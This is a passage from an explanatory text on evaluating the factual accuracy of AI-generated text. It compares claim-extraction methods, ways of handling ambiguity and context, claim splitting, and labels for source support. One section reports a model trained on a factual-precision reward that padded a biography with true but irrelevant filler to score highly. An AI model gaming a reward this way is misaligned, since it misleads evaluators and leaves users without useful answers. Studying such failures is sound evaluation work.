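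Three people compared the lists of claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts and chose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements, and 19 of those preferences were marginal. This is strong evidence that people found VeriScore's lists more sensible. But the researchers ran SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money, and that check might have removed some of the statements the raters disliked.

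Metropolitansky and Larson measured omissions more directly. They compared each extractor's output with human labels for the 5,900 sentences from Copilot answers that remained after exclusions. In the sentence-level test, an extractor is right if it extracts at least one claim from a sentence that contains one, or nothing from a sentence that doesn't.

This test can miss serious faults. For example, an extractor passes if it turns "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" into "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes", although it has lost both numbers and kept the opinion. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore added an element-level test. A language model divided each sentence into pieces of information, then labelled each piece as verifiable or unverifiable and as covered or not covered by the extracted claims. The researchers reviewed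 a sample and agreed with 97% of the coverage labels.

All figures in the table are percentages. Precision measures how much of the content an extractor kept was verifiable, and recall measures how much of the verifiable content it kept. The last column gives the share of unverifiable elements that the extracted claims did not state explicitly. DnD is another method that splits every sentence.

| Method | Sentence precision | Sentence recall | Element precision | Element recall | Unverifiable elements left out |
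|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 64.3 | 99.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 | 26.2 |
| DnD | 63.5 | 99.6 | 81.2 | 92.2 | 19.5 |
| VeriScore | 98.2 | 67.8 | 98.6 | 56.1 | 96.9 |
| Claimify | 93.2 | 93.9 | 96.7 | 87.6 | 88.8 |

SAFE extracted statements from 98.7% of the sentences in the Copilot answers, and VeriScore from 40.4%. About 3,700 of the 5,900 sentences in the test contained a factual claim. VeriScore extracted nothing from roughly 1,200 of those. SAFE missed only about 20, but it also extracted statements from about 2,000 of the 2,200 sentences without a factual claim. SAFE was therefore hardly better at picking out sentences with factual claims than accepting every sentence, which would have given a precision of 63%.

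Claimify kept about as many verifiable elements as SAFE while leaving out most of the unverifiable ones. VeriScore left out even more unverifiable elements, but it also left out 44% of the verifiable ones. This may be partly because VeriScore defines a claim more narrowly, as a single event or state.

Low recall does not necessarily lower a precision score. In the example of 20 statements, an extractor that missed the three unsupported claims and removed the opinions would give a precision of 12/12. VeriScore's cautious extraction could therefore make an answer look more accurate than it is if the claims it misses are more likely to be wrong than the ones it extracts.

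Claimify was likely to do well in this test because Metropolitansky and Larson designed both the system and the test. They used one dataset and one language model. Claimify's instructions also share many examples with the annotators' guidelines, several of them word for word, including "Technological progress should be inclusive". The instructions therefore described in detail the distinction the annotators were making, while the other systems used different definitions.

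The test also excluded sentences that Claimify had rejected as too ambiguous. This probably made little difference. Most of the excluded sentences were fragments, references or other invalid text, and only around 70 seem to have been removed for ambiguity alone. Even if all of these contained factual claims, including them would lower Claimify's sentence recall by only about two percentage points.

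### Tests by other researchers

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, compared five extractors using a newer model, GPT-5.1. They took 600 sentences from Wikipedia biographies in English, French, Chinese and Azerbaijani and had people prepare reference lists of claims in English. Claimify came first in every language. When only exact matches in meaning counted, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.2, compared with 49.5 for VeriScore and 32.2 for FActScore. When partial matches also counted, Claimify's lead over VeriScore shrank from about 22 points to about five.

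The smaller lead is probably the fairer estimate, because the annotators prepared the reference lists by revising drafts from a system based on Claimify. The test is also a weak measure of how well systems filter out opinions, since biographies contain few of them.

In an audit of VeriScore by Amatya and colleagues, two of the researchers independently examined 300 extracted claims, and both judged that 24 of them (8%) were not claims. The researchers had balanced the sample between supported and unsupported claims and between relevant and irrelevant ones, so the 8% is not an estimate for VeriScore as a whole. From one biography of a singer, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles and labelled them supported. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

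Cleaner lists of claims help a checker mainly if they lead to better verdicts. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) tested this with their own small extractor in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*. Like Claimify, it first checks whether a sentence contains anything verifiable and keeps only that part. The researchers trained it to produce well-formed claims that led a separate checking model to the right verdict.

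The study compared verdicts in six settings using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts. FActScore's method averaged 22.9 claims per text and a macro-F1 of 65.5. VeriScore averaged 8.3 claims and scored 69.8, while the new extractor averaged 8.1 claims and scored 71.8. The methods that extracted fewer claims gave slightly better verdicts and left less to check. But on Copilot answers, the longest texts in the study, every method was close to chance, with balanced accuracy between about 50% (chance level) and 56%. The study therefore doesn't show that filtering improves verdicts on long answers of this kind.

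Social media posts create a different problem because a sarcastic remark may carry the main claim. In *UNH at CheckThat! 2025*, Wilder, Kadapala and colleagues (2025) adapted Claimify's steps to extract one central claim from each post. One post gives a US senator's salary as $174,000, presents a photograph as Joe Biden's house and adds "seems legit". A small model the team trained on the competition's examples extracted only the claim that Biden owned the house. Two other methods, one based on Claimify, captured the suggestion that he could not have afforded it on his salary, and the team preferred their outputs.

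The small model still scored higher across the competition's test posts, at 0.37 against 0.33. The score measures how closely the wording matches a reference claim, and Wilder and colleagues doubt that it shows which claims help a fact-checker. The reference claim for the Biden post mentioned a senator's salary but left out the figure and the suggestion that he couldn't afford the house.

### Filtering after extraction

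Some newer systems deliberately extract too many claims and then filter them. *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI-generated answers about the news, first uses a model to identify everything that might be verifiable, then selects which claims to keep. This order lets a person review the rejected statements and recover any rejected by mistake.

*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, sorts the extracted claims by type and checks only those that need outside evidence. With GPT-5-mini, this sorting reached an F1 score of 79. *DEER* describes non-verifiable claims as "safely excluded", but if precision and recall were equal, about one in five of the claims selected for checking would not need outside evidence, and the system would miss about one in five of those that did.

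*Peerify* argues that it is better to miss a claim than to extract a badly worded one, because a missed claim only reduces coverage while a badly worded one makes later verdicts unreliable. The paper tests extractors on peer reviews, which mix facts about the reviewed work with opinions of it. A Gemma model extracted 2,464 claims and found 76.2% of those on the reference list. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, extracted only 923 claims, with a precision of 0.889. *Peerify* therefore uses Qwen3-4B for the most reliable parts of its benchmark.

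That is sensible for a benchmark, which needs clean examples and can leave out some claims. For an editor checking the Harrow Bridge summary, catching every claim matters more than filtering out all the advice, because a stray piece of advice takes a few seconds to look at, while a wrong reopening date that the extractor misses may go into print.

### True claims that add nothing

Filtering out opinions still leaves filler, which may be verifiable and true. In an example from Amatya and colleagues, a model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate and soil. Search results supported these claims. The researchers had trained the model with a reward based largely on the share of supported claims, and the answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on that part of the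 reward.

Filler of this kind appeared in about two fifths of the biographies from every model that wrote at length. Repetition can also raise scores. One answer yielded two slightly different versions of the claim that a woman was a community leader, and VeriScore counted both as supported. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), which uses VeriScore's extraction method to compare answers with a fixed list of claims, therefore removes duplicates before checking.

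Irrelevant claims are harder to remove than duplicates. SAFE's relevance check was meant to remove them, but Song and colleagues left such a check out of VeriScore after finding that it also removed verifiable claims. When Amatya and colleagues put one back, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general instructions. In their audit, the two annotators agreed with 99% of the model's decisions to keep a claim but with only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The filter therefore discarded many relevant claims along with the filler, so filler probably affects precision less than those drops suggest.

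## Missing context and sentences with more than one reading

A sentence can pass a filter for opinions and still be impossible to check. Sentence 5 of the Harrow Bridge summary, "They later criticised the decision", looks like a factual claim, but it is unclear who criticised what. The grammar suggests that "they" is the council, mentioned in the previous sentence, and that the decision is its approval of the repairs. But councils rarely criticise what they have just approved, so a reader may take "they" to mean residents, or drivers annoyed by the closure. Each reading is a different claim and needs different evidence.

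The news item reports no criticism by anyone, so a checker could mark the sentence as unsupported without choosing between these readings. The ambiguity matters more if an editor wants to find a second source. The editor could look up the length of a bridge directly, but would have to decide what this sentence means before searching for the criticism.

### Fixing the meaning

Rashkin and colleagues deal with missing context by using a sentence's *explicature*, a term from linguistics for a paraphrase that keeps the meaning the sentence has in context but makes sense without that context. In their dialogue about George Harrison's first solo album, the system answers "he was 25 years old". The explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released", and the checker compares this with the source.

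Replacing "he" with a name would not be enough. "George Harrison was 25 years old" was true for one year of his life, and the sentence doesn't indicate when in his life it describes. But a reader can interpret "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" if they know when it was written. Rashkin and colleagues use the term *standalone proposition* for a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once the time is known.

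Even a fragment such as "25 years old" can have a full explicature, because the user's question supplies the rest. But if the system had answered "it was 25" or "the band was The Beatles", a reader could not tell what "it" or "the band" meant. Rashkin and colleagues class such sentences as uninterpretable and exclude them from their definition of attribution, whatever the source contains.

Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge interpretability before seeing the source, which might otherwise have filled in missing context. People routinely work out what others mean by unclear remarks in conversation, and the researchers expected annotators to do the same with machine-generated text.

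This first judgement can change the results a lot. Rashkin and colleagues tested answers from a small version of T5, a Google language model, before and after extra training on the task. Annotators found 43% of the answers interpretable before the training and 99% after it. The source supported fairly similar shares of the interpretable answers, 82.6% before and 87.9% after, but the supported share of all answers rose from about 36% to about 87%.

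Annotators agreed closely on which of these short answers were interpretable (alpha 0.91), but much less on which news summaries were (alpha 0.46). Two of the researchers also judged 50 of the summaries, and their agreement with the annotators was no better than chance (alpha −0.04). The researchers were stricter. For example, they rejected a summary that the annotators accepted, which began "in fact, it's an advert" without first saying what "it" was.

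### Unclear words and unclear structure

Claimify, the extraction system by Metropolitansky and Larson, checks for two types of ambiguity after it has removed opinions and advice. *Referential ambiguity* means that a word or phrase could refer to different things. In "They will update the policy next year", a reader needs to know who "they" are, which policy it is and when the sentence was written. *Structural ambiguity* means that the grammar allows more than one reading even if every word is clear. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that Company A did so in energy and Company B in agriculture.

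Structural ambiguity can also obscure who said what. One sentence from a Copilot answer begins "According to CNN" and calls solar power one of the best potential solutions to the climate crisis. It then adds that solar power could dominate the US electricity grid in as little as ten years. CNN may have made that prediction, or Copilot may have added it. If the CNN article contains only the praise, the sentence misrepresents CNN on one reading but not on the other. (The sentence also has a referential ambiguity, because nothing in the answer shows when the ten years begin.)

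Claimify uses a language model to decide whether a group of readers who had the question and the surrounding sentences would probably agree on one reading. If the context explained that Company A builds solar panels and Company B helps farms use less water, readers would probably match each company to its field. If the context only called the companies "environmental pioneers", readers would have no basis for choosing. Claimify rewrites a sentence if the context resolves the ambiguity. Otherwise it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even if parts of it are clear and verifiable.

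This caution is justified because a wrong guess produces a claim that isn't in the output, and checking that claim doesn't test the output. But the rule also discards content that a person could check. Another Copilot answer lists "the announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018". Taniguchi may have announced the project or created it. On both readings, someone announced a winning project on that date, but Claimify drops the date too because Taniguchi's role is unclear. Keeping what the readings share and sending the rest to a person would be less wasteful.

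At this stage, Claimify rejected only 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences as ambiguous, depending on the language model. But when Metropolitansky and Larson removed the stage, the system's element-level score (macro-F1, which here gives equal weight to verifiable and unverifiable content) fell from 83.7 to 75.9. One likely reason for such a large drop is that the stage also checks for interpretations the writer may have added. In "John emphasized the support he received", followed by "highlighting the importance of mentorship", either John or the writer could be doing the highlighting.

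These figures don't show whether Claimify rejects the right sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson didn't ask groups of readers whether they agreed on a reading, and they left the accuracy of this stage to future research. The disagreement between Rashkin's annotators and researchers suggests that the answer would depend on the readers.

Missing dates are harder to catch than ambiguous words. Claimify may accept "The unemployment rate decreased in California" because no phrase in it has two meanings, although a checker needs to know the period. Under Rashkin and colleagues' definition, no one could judge the sentence without a time. Metropolitansky and Larson accept this limitation because so many ordinary sentences lack dates that rejecting them all would leave too little to check.

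### Adding the right amount of context

*Decontextualisation* means rewriting a sentence so that it keeps its meaning when read alone. Claim extractors need it because the checking stage usually sees each claim without the rest of the answer. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a claim from a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson, that "she" won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Changing "she" to "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because a page about another Ann Jansson could then appear to support the claim. Changing it to "Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer" prevents this.

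Too much detail can make a claim harder to support. If the claim also gave her date of birth and her club, a page that reported the medal but not the date of birth would no longer fully support it. Gunjal and Durrett therefore want a claim to identify the people and events it concerns. Among the versions that do so, they prefer the one that the most documents fully support. For a claim about Jason Martin, "rugby player" is better than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys" because more documents are likely to mention it.

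To measure the harm from extra detail, Gunjal and Durrett took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and added context to them using two sets of instructions. For example, a claim that an album came out in 2018 became a claim about the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area". They then had a language model write articles that supported the other facts in an answer but left out one of the added details, such as the album being a compilation. A checker might reject the longer claim because of that missing detail, and an editor might then change a correct date. After reviewing the flagged cases by hand, Gunjal and Durrett found unnecessary detail of this kind in 1.7% of claims with SAFE's instructions and 9.6% with looser ones. At the higher rate, a biography with 30 claims would contain about three such claims.

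In a second experiment, Gunjal and Durrett checked 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on a page about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% for claims without added context, 73.4% with SAFE's instructions, 74.7% with their own method and 76.2% with the looser instructions, even though the looser instructions added the most unnecessary detail. The evidence for their method comes from a review of 25 claims, in which 52% of its versions were clear without being overloaded, compared with 24% for SAFE and 16% for the looser instructions.

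Extra context helped most with claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, but the checker still passed most of them. It judged 22.4% of these claims correctly without added context and 38.8% with the best method.

Metropolitansky and Larson object that Gunjal and Durrett's method relies on what the language model learned about a name in training, which may be wrong, and always requires the model to choose a meaning. Claimify takes context only from the question and the answer, and it puts inferred words in brackets so that a checker can tell them apart from the words of the original sentence. For example, given a question about celebrities' views on the Middle East and the sentence "John has called for peace", it may add "[a celebrity]" and "[in the Middle East]".

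### Testing whether missing context matters

People find it hard to judge how much context a claim needs. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate this with a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which Jane Doe's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker who finds Smith opposing the regulation of AI or healthcare might reject it, even though his opposition doesn't contradict the original sentence. By contrast, a claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount looks incomplete but is unambiguous, because only the US Supreme Court fits.

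They therefore test whether the missing context would change the verdict:

1. A language model writes the fullest version of the claim, adding all the context that the question and answer provide. This version must entail the short one. If nothing is missing, the test ends here.
2. The system searches for evidence separately for each version.
3. A language model judges whether each version's evidence supports it. If the short claim has support, the model also judges whether the same evidence supports the full claim.

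The table lists the possible outcomes and how often each occurred, in per cent, when the system searched with Google.

| Short claim, its own evidence | Full claim, its own evidence | Full claim, short claim's evidence | Judged desirable? | Claimify | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context missing | – | – | Yes | 16.3 | 13.2 |
| Supported | Supported | Supported | Yes | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| Supported | Supported | Not supported | No | 7.9 | 9.8 |
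| Supported | Not supported | Supported | Yes | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Supported | Not supported | Not supported | No | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Not supported | Supported | – | No | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Not supported | Not supported | – | Yes | 10.8 | 9.8 |

John Smith's case belongs in the second-to-last row, where the short claim fails and the full one passes. The third row covers claims that pass for the wrong reason. For example, a man named Miller has been described as "the architect" of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and the extractor shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect". A page about a John Miller who designs buildings supports the short claim. Both versions pass, but the evidence for the short one is about the wrong man. The fourth row favours the short claim, because searching with it found evidence for both versions and searching with the full claim did not.

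With Google Search, 80.6% of Claimify's claims had desirable outcomes, compared with 78.4% for DnD, 78.3% for VeriScore and 78.2% for SAFE. With Bing, Claimify's 80.5% was not significantly better than VeriScore's 79.3%. The lead is even smaller if only changed verdicts count. With Google, the two versions of a claim received conflicting verdicts in 11.5% of cases for Claimify and 11.9% for VeriScore. These figures leave out the fourth row, where the full claim failed only because of its search. Most of Claimify's advantage over VeriScore came from having fewer claims that were judged supported by evidence for something else.

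The test also gives credit when the search finds no support for either version, so a poor search can raise an extractor's score. Removing Claimify's disambiguation stage did not significantly change the result, which was 80.9% without the stage and 80.5% with it. The stage may still prevent misreadings, but this test doesn't detect that benefit.

A checker who already has the source uses the same evidence for the short and full versions of a claim. If that evidence supports the full version, it must also support the short one, because the full version entails it. Missing context can therefore mislead a careful checker only by leading them to accept a claim whose full version would fail. Suppose a traveller asks whether the Harrow Bridge was open in July 2025, and the model answers, "Yes, the bridge was open." The news item contradicts this answer when the date is included, but supports it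 when the date is left out, because the bridge had been open for decades.

### How far to split a claim

How long a claim should be depends on its context and on how far it is split, and splitting has no natural end. Metropolitansky and Larson start with "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which contains one claim about each state. It could be split further, into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Extraction methods stop at different points. Gunjal and Durrett cite an earlier comparison in which one method found an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another found 32.9.

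Some sentences lose their main point when a system splits them, such as the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent. Song and colleagues give another example, the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation. Evidence for the victory and the reputation doesn't show that the victory strengthened his reputation.

To check a comparison, such as a claim that one bridge cost more to repair than another, a checker has to find both costs and compare them. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of real claims involving numbers, found comparisons among the hardest claims to verify for this reason. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries because a summary can mislead even when each statement in it is supported, for instance by putting the statements in the wrong order.

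Leaving claims whole is also risky. *CREDENCE* (2026), which presents a system for splitting claims, describes how strong evidence for two parts of a claim can lead a checker to overlook evidence against a third. Magomere and colleagues saw the same pattern in their errors, where the checker accepted claims with several parts based on evidence for only some of those parts. Splitting prevents this error only if the final verdict takes account of the refuted part. *CREDENCE* is inconsistent about how it reaches that verdict, describing a majority vote in one passage and, in another, a rule that one refuted part refutes the whole claim. A majority vote would still accept a claim with two supported parts and one refuted part.

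Studies disagree on whether splitting claims improves verdicts, as Hu, Long and Wang (2024) note in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. *QuanTemp*, which covers numerical claims, reports that splitting improved macro-F1 by 31.6%, although some errors came from splitting too far or not far enough. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), also about numerical claims, splitting made verdicts worse because some of the resulting questions led the model to side issues. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that no fixed rule will work well because some claims contain far more facts than others, and proposes a system that adjusts how far it splits.

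In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the conflict. They split 399 complex claims from tweets about breaking news into 1,169 parts. Annotators judged each part and marked the sentences in news articles that justified their verdict. A language model then decided whether each whole claim was true or false, with different amounts of help.

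| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with human verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with human verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts with the model's own verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Parts with the model's own verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

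Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting a claim helps when each part comes with its own evidence and a reliable verdict. Their figures suggest that the verdicts matter at least as much as the evidence. When the model had the right sentences for each part, selected by people, but no verdicts, it did slightly worse than when it judged the claim whole. Human verdicts gave the model much of the answer. The score of 0.596 is closer to what an automatic system could achieve, but it varied too much between runs to show a clear gain and still relied on people to select the evidence. On two other datasets without such selections, splitting made no significant difference on one and reduced macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on the other.

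When the source is short, a checker can match each part of a sentence to its evidence by eye. Splitting a sentence into separate claims is useful for sentence 4 of the Harrow Bridge summary, which the news item supports only in part. Sentence 1, "The bridge closed in March 2025 after cracks were found", is better left whole. Splitting it into one claim that the bridge closed and another that cracks were found would drop the word "after", so a summary that reversed the order of events would pass the same check.

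## Deciding whether a source supports a claim

Once the meaning of a claim is clear, the checker compares the claim with the source. Few claims repeat the source word for word, so the checker needs a rule for how far the two may differ and labels for the result.

### The "according to" test

The annotation method of Rashkin and colleagues rests on a formal definition, *Attributable to Identified Sources* (AIS). A sentence meets the definition if four conditions hold:

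1. The system supplies a set of passages, P, along with the sentence.
2. A reader can interpret the sentence in its context.
3. Its explicature (the paraphrase that makes sense without the context) is a statement and not, for example, a question.
4. A "generic hearer" would affirm, "with a chosen level of confidence", the words "According to P, s", where s is the explicature, understood as of a given time.

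Under the first condition, a correct sentence without a source fails. A sentence can also pass when paired with one passage and fail when paired with another.

For the Harrow Bridge summary, P is the whole news item. Sentence 1 passes because a reader would accept "According to the news item, the Harrow Bridge closed in March 2025 after cracks were found."

Sentence 2 becomes "According to the news item, the Harrow Bridge was shut for six months." This also passes because Rashkin and colleagues explicitly allow arithmetic and other reasoning that combines several passages.

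Sentence 6 fails the test because "According to the news item, the Harrow Bridge is 310 metres long" would misreport the item even if the bridge were that long. Adding "According to the news item" turns a claim about the bridge into a claim about the source, so a checker doesn't need to know the bridge's length.

### Who the hearer is and how sure they must be

No generic hearer exists, and Rashkin and colleagues accept that real annotators will differ in cultural background and expertise. They illustrate this with a passage that gives the running times of three films: 178 minutes for the theatrical edition of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, 179 for *The Two Towers* and 201 for *The Return of the King*. The claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures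 are for theatrical editions. Someone who has seen the films may not notice either step. (Whether a checker may use such knowledge at all is a separate question.)

People can disagree about whether a name in a source refers to the person in the claim. In one test, a system answered a question about John Mayer's charity work by naming a fund he had created in 2002. The cited document referred to the fund's creator only as "mayer". The annotators accepted the answer, but two of the researchers, acting as experts, rejected it because the document might have meant another Mayer. That seems too cautious, since the document's next sentence mentions the fund auctioning "john mayer items".

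The definition doesn't specify the "chosen level of confidence" either. In the study, five annotators answered yes or no and the majority decided. This measures how many annotators accept a claim, not how sure they are, so three who find it barely acceptable can outvote two who are certain it fails. The experts could also mark a case "either option acceptable", which allows for claims with no single right verdict.

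The open wording lets people adapt the definition to their purpose. A nurse checking a dose can demand more certainty than a traveller checking how long a bridge was shut. But two studies can report AIS scores using different thresholds, and readers can't tell that from the scores alone.

### Labels for the result

Rashkin and colleagues use a yes/no question to keep the annotators' task simple. The drawback is that a "no" doesn't distinguish between a wrong date, a missing detail and an irrelevant page.

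Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, call an answer *attributable* if the reference fully supports it, *contradictory* if it conflicts with the reference, and *extrapolatory* if the reference lacks the information to settle it. One answer put German unemployment in 2020 at 4.31%, but the page it cited gave 3.81%, so the answer is contradictory. Another gave the average price of a gallon of petrol in California as $6.34, citing an article from the American broadcaster NPR. The excerpt gives a national average of $4.865 and mentions that the price was above $5 in ten states. Yue and colleagues label this answer extrapolatory.

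The petrol answer is hard to label because it begins "According to a news article by NPR", so it makes one claim about the price and another about what the article says. If the full article gives no price for California, the claim about the article is false even if the price is right. "Extrapolatory" then fits the claim about the price, and "contradictory" arguably fits the claim about the article.

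"Extrapolatory" also covers sources on the wrong subject. Yue and colleagues constructed an example in which a claim about the apostle Paul's "thorn" in his side cites a page about thorn, a letter of the Old English alphabet. Unlike the petrol answer, which needs a fuller source on the same subject, this claim needs a different source. Some label sets add a label such as "irrelevant" to separate these cases.

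*Constructing a Japanese Verdict Prediction Dataset for Fact-Checking of LLM-Generated Texts* (Masano, Kiyomaru et al., 2026) uses six labels. Four are "fully supported", "partially supported", "fully refuted" and "not enough information". The other two, "inferentially supported" and "inferentially refuted", are for cases where the reader must draw an unstated inference or use background knowledge. For example, the claim that Tenpyo culture peaked under Emperor Shomu doesn't strictly follow from the statement that it "is the culture of the period of Emperor Shomu", but most readers would infer it because people usually name a culture's period after its height. Under strict entailment, this claim would get the same neutral label as a claim the evidence doesn't mention.

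The table applies the published definitions of four label sets to claims about the Harrow Bridge, with the news item as the source.

| Claim | Rashkin and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Yue and colleagues | Masano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed in March 2025 after cracks were found. | Attributable | Supported | Attributable | Fully supported |
| The bridge was shut for six months. | Attributable | Supported | Attributable | Probably inferentially supported |
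| The 310-metre bridge reopened in September 2025. | Not attributable | Inconclusive | Extrapolatory | Partially supported |
| The bridge is 310 metres long. | Not attributable | Inconclusive | Extrapolatory | Not enough information |
| The bridge reopened in October 2025. | Not attributable | Contradicted | Contradictory | Fully refuted |

Using more labels captures finer distinctions but makes labelling harder. Masano and colleagues had two annotators independently label each pair of claim and evidence. On claims from answers to quiz questions, the first annotator chose "inferentially supported" 1,672 times. The second annotator chose the same label for only 22% of these, "fully supported" for 50% and "not enough information" for 22%. Most of the disagreement was about how directly the evidence supported the claim. An editor who only needs to know whether a sentence can stay could merge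 "fully supported" and "inferentially supported" and avoid much of this disagreement.

### Claims with a supported and an unsupported part

The news item supports the reopening date in "The 310-metre bridge reopened in September 2025" but doesn't mention the bridge's length. Under the *conjunctive rule*, a text counts as supported only if every part of it is supported, so the claim fails. Rashkin and colleagues follow this rule when they ask whether the source supports "all" of the information, and Song and colleagues follow it too. Both methods give this claim the same label as the claim that the bridge is 310 metres long.

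A *partial support* label means that the evidence supports only some of a claim. Masano and colleagues give the example of a claim that the fighter Bob Sapp is from Colorado, in the United States, checked against evidence that he is from the United States. An editor can infer from the label that some of the claim can stay, but not which part. If the claim were split before checking, the editor could see that the evidence supports "Bob Sapp is from the United States" but not "Bob Sapp is from Colorado."

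Whether a claim gets the partial label can depend on how the sentence arranges its facts. Masano and colleagues use the label when the evidence supports "the main part of the claim" but not all the details. If a source confirms that a bridge reopened in September 2025 but doesn't give its length, "The 310-metre bridge reopened in September 2025" is partially supported, because its main part is the reopening. The main part of "The bridge, which reopened in September 2025, is 310 metres long" is the length, so an annotator could reasonably choose "not enough information" for the same two facts.

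Partial refutation has no matching label, because one false part makes the whole claim false. If the source gives a different reopening date, it contradicts "The 310-metre bridge reopened in October 2025", even if the length is correct. Song and colleagues treat contradiction the same way.

The conjunctive rule is hard on long claims. Suppose a source supports each part of a claim with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it supports all n parts is

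P(all supported) = pⁿ.

If each part of a claim has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, and a claim passes only when all its parts are supported, then a claim with one part passes 90% of the time, one with three parts 73% and one with five parts 59%. A model that puts more details into each sentence will therefore get a lower score, even if each detail is as reliable as another model's. In practice the parts are rarely independent, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

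### When the source doesn't mention something

A source that doesn't mention a claim doesn't refute it. Masano and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes marked such claims as refuted anyway. Given a list of several works by Dostoevsky and the claim that he wrote *Fathers and Sons*, the model labelled the claim as inferentially refuted because the title wasn't on the list. The claim is false, since Turgenev wrote the novel, but an incomplete list of Dostoevsky's works can't establish that.

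To find a refutation, the checker looks for a statement that differs from the claim, then decides whether both could be true. Two different figures for Germany's unemployment rate in the same year, by the same measure, can't both be true. But one of the Japanese claims was that producers make *mentaiko*, a spicy seafood product, from the milt of Alaska pollock, and the evidence described how they make it from the roe. Annotators who assumed that mentaiko comes only from roe could call the claim refuted, while others could point out that the evidence didn't exclude milt.

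Search results rarely contradict a claim directly. Song and colleagues checked 320 claims against up to ten Google results each, which supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 2.8%. Among the inconclusive claims, 128 (40% of the total) had at least one part that the results neither supported nor contradicted, and 7 (2.2%) had a part that some results supported and others contradicted.

The annotators saw only the titles, links and short extracts from the results, not the full pages. The full pages may therefore have supported some of the 128 claims. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues later merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one label, "unsupported". Only about 6% of the claims under that label were contradicted, so it is a poor measure of how often a model is wrong.

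Unsettled claims become more common as subjects become more obscure. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and continuing with the subjects each article linked to. They sampled articles at different numbers of links from the start, which is a rough measure of obscurity. They extracted up to ten claims from each article and had another model compare them with Wikipedia's article on the same subject. The last three columns are percentages of claims.

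| Links from the start | Subjects checked | Supported | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6 | 1.1 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 168 | 80.3 | 0.6 | 19.1 |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6 | 1.4 | 26.0 |
| 5 | 111 | 69.0 | 1.2 | 29.8 |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0 | 1.0 | 43.0 |

The share of supported claims fell from 94% to 56%, while the share of refuted claims never rose above 2%. The first row covers only ten subjects, but the decline is clear without it. The table leaves out subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, which made up about half of the sample at six links.

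At six links, even if every verdict is right, the share of claims that are true could be anywhere from 56% to 99%. The figures therefore don't establish Saeed and Razniewski's conclusion that the model isn't making more false claims about obscure subjects and that the evidence just doesn't cover the facts it states. In a companion paper about the project's website, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), they more carefully describe the unsettled claims as either little-known facts or plausible inventions, and concede that the evidence doesn't show which.

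A second source can sometimes settle claims that the first leaves unsettled. The website's page on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics has ten claims, of which Wikipedia supports four and leaves six unsettled. A selection of other websites supports five of those six. The researchers chose this single example for a demonstration. In a random sample of articles, the same selection of websites left 43% of claims unsettled, compared with 30% for Wikipedia, though the two sources covered different subjects.

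How an editor should interpret missing support depends on the kind of text, as the contrast between the 2020 news summaries and Google's search answers showed. When a source doesn't settle a claim, the checker has reason to look further and needs other evidence to call the claim false.

### Additions and overstatements

A claim can go beyond its source in two ways. An *addition* introduces a point the source doesn't cover, while an *overstatement* makes the source's point stronger or broader. If the Harrow Bridge summary included a claim that inspectors found cracks in two cables and rust on the railings, the rust would be an addition. A claim that they found cracks in every cable would be an overstatement.

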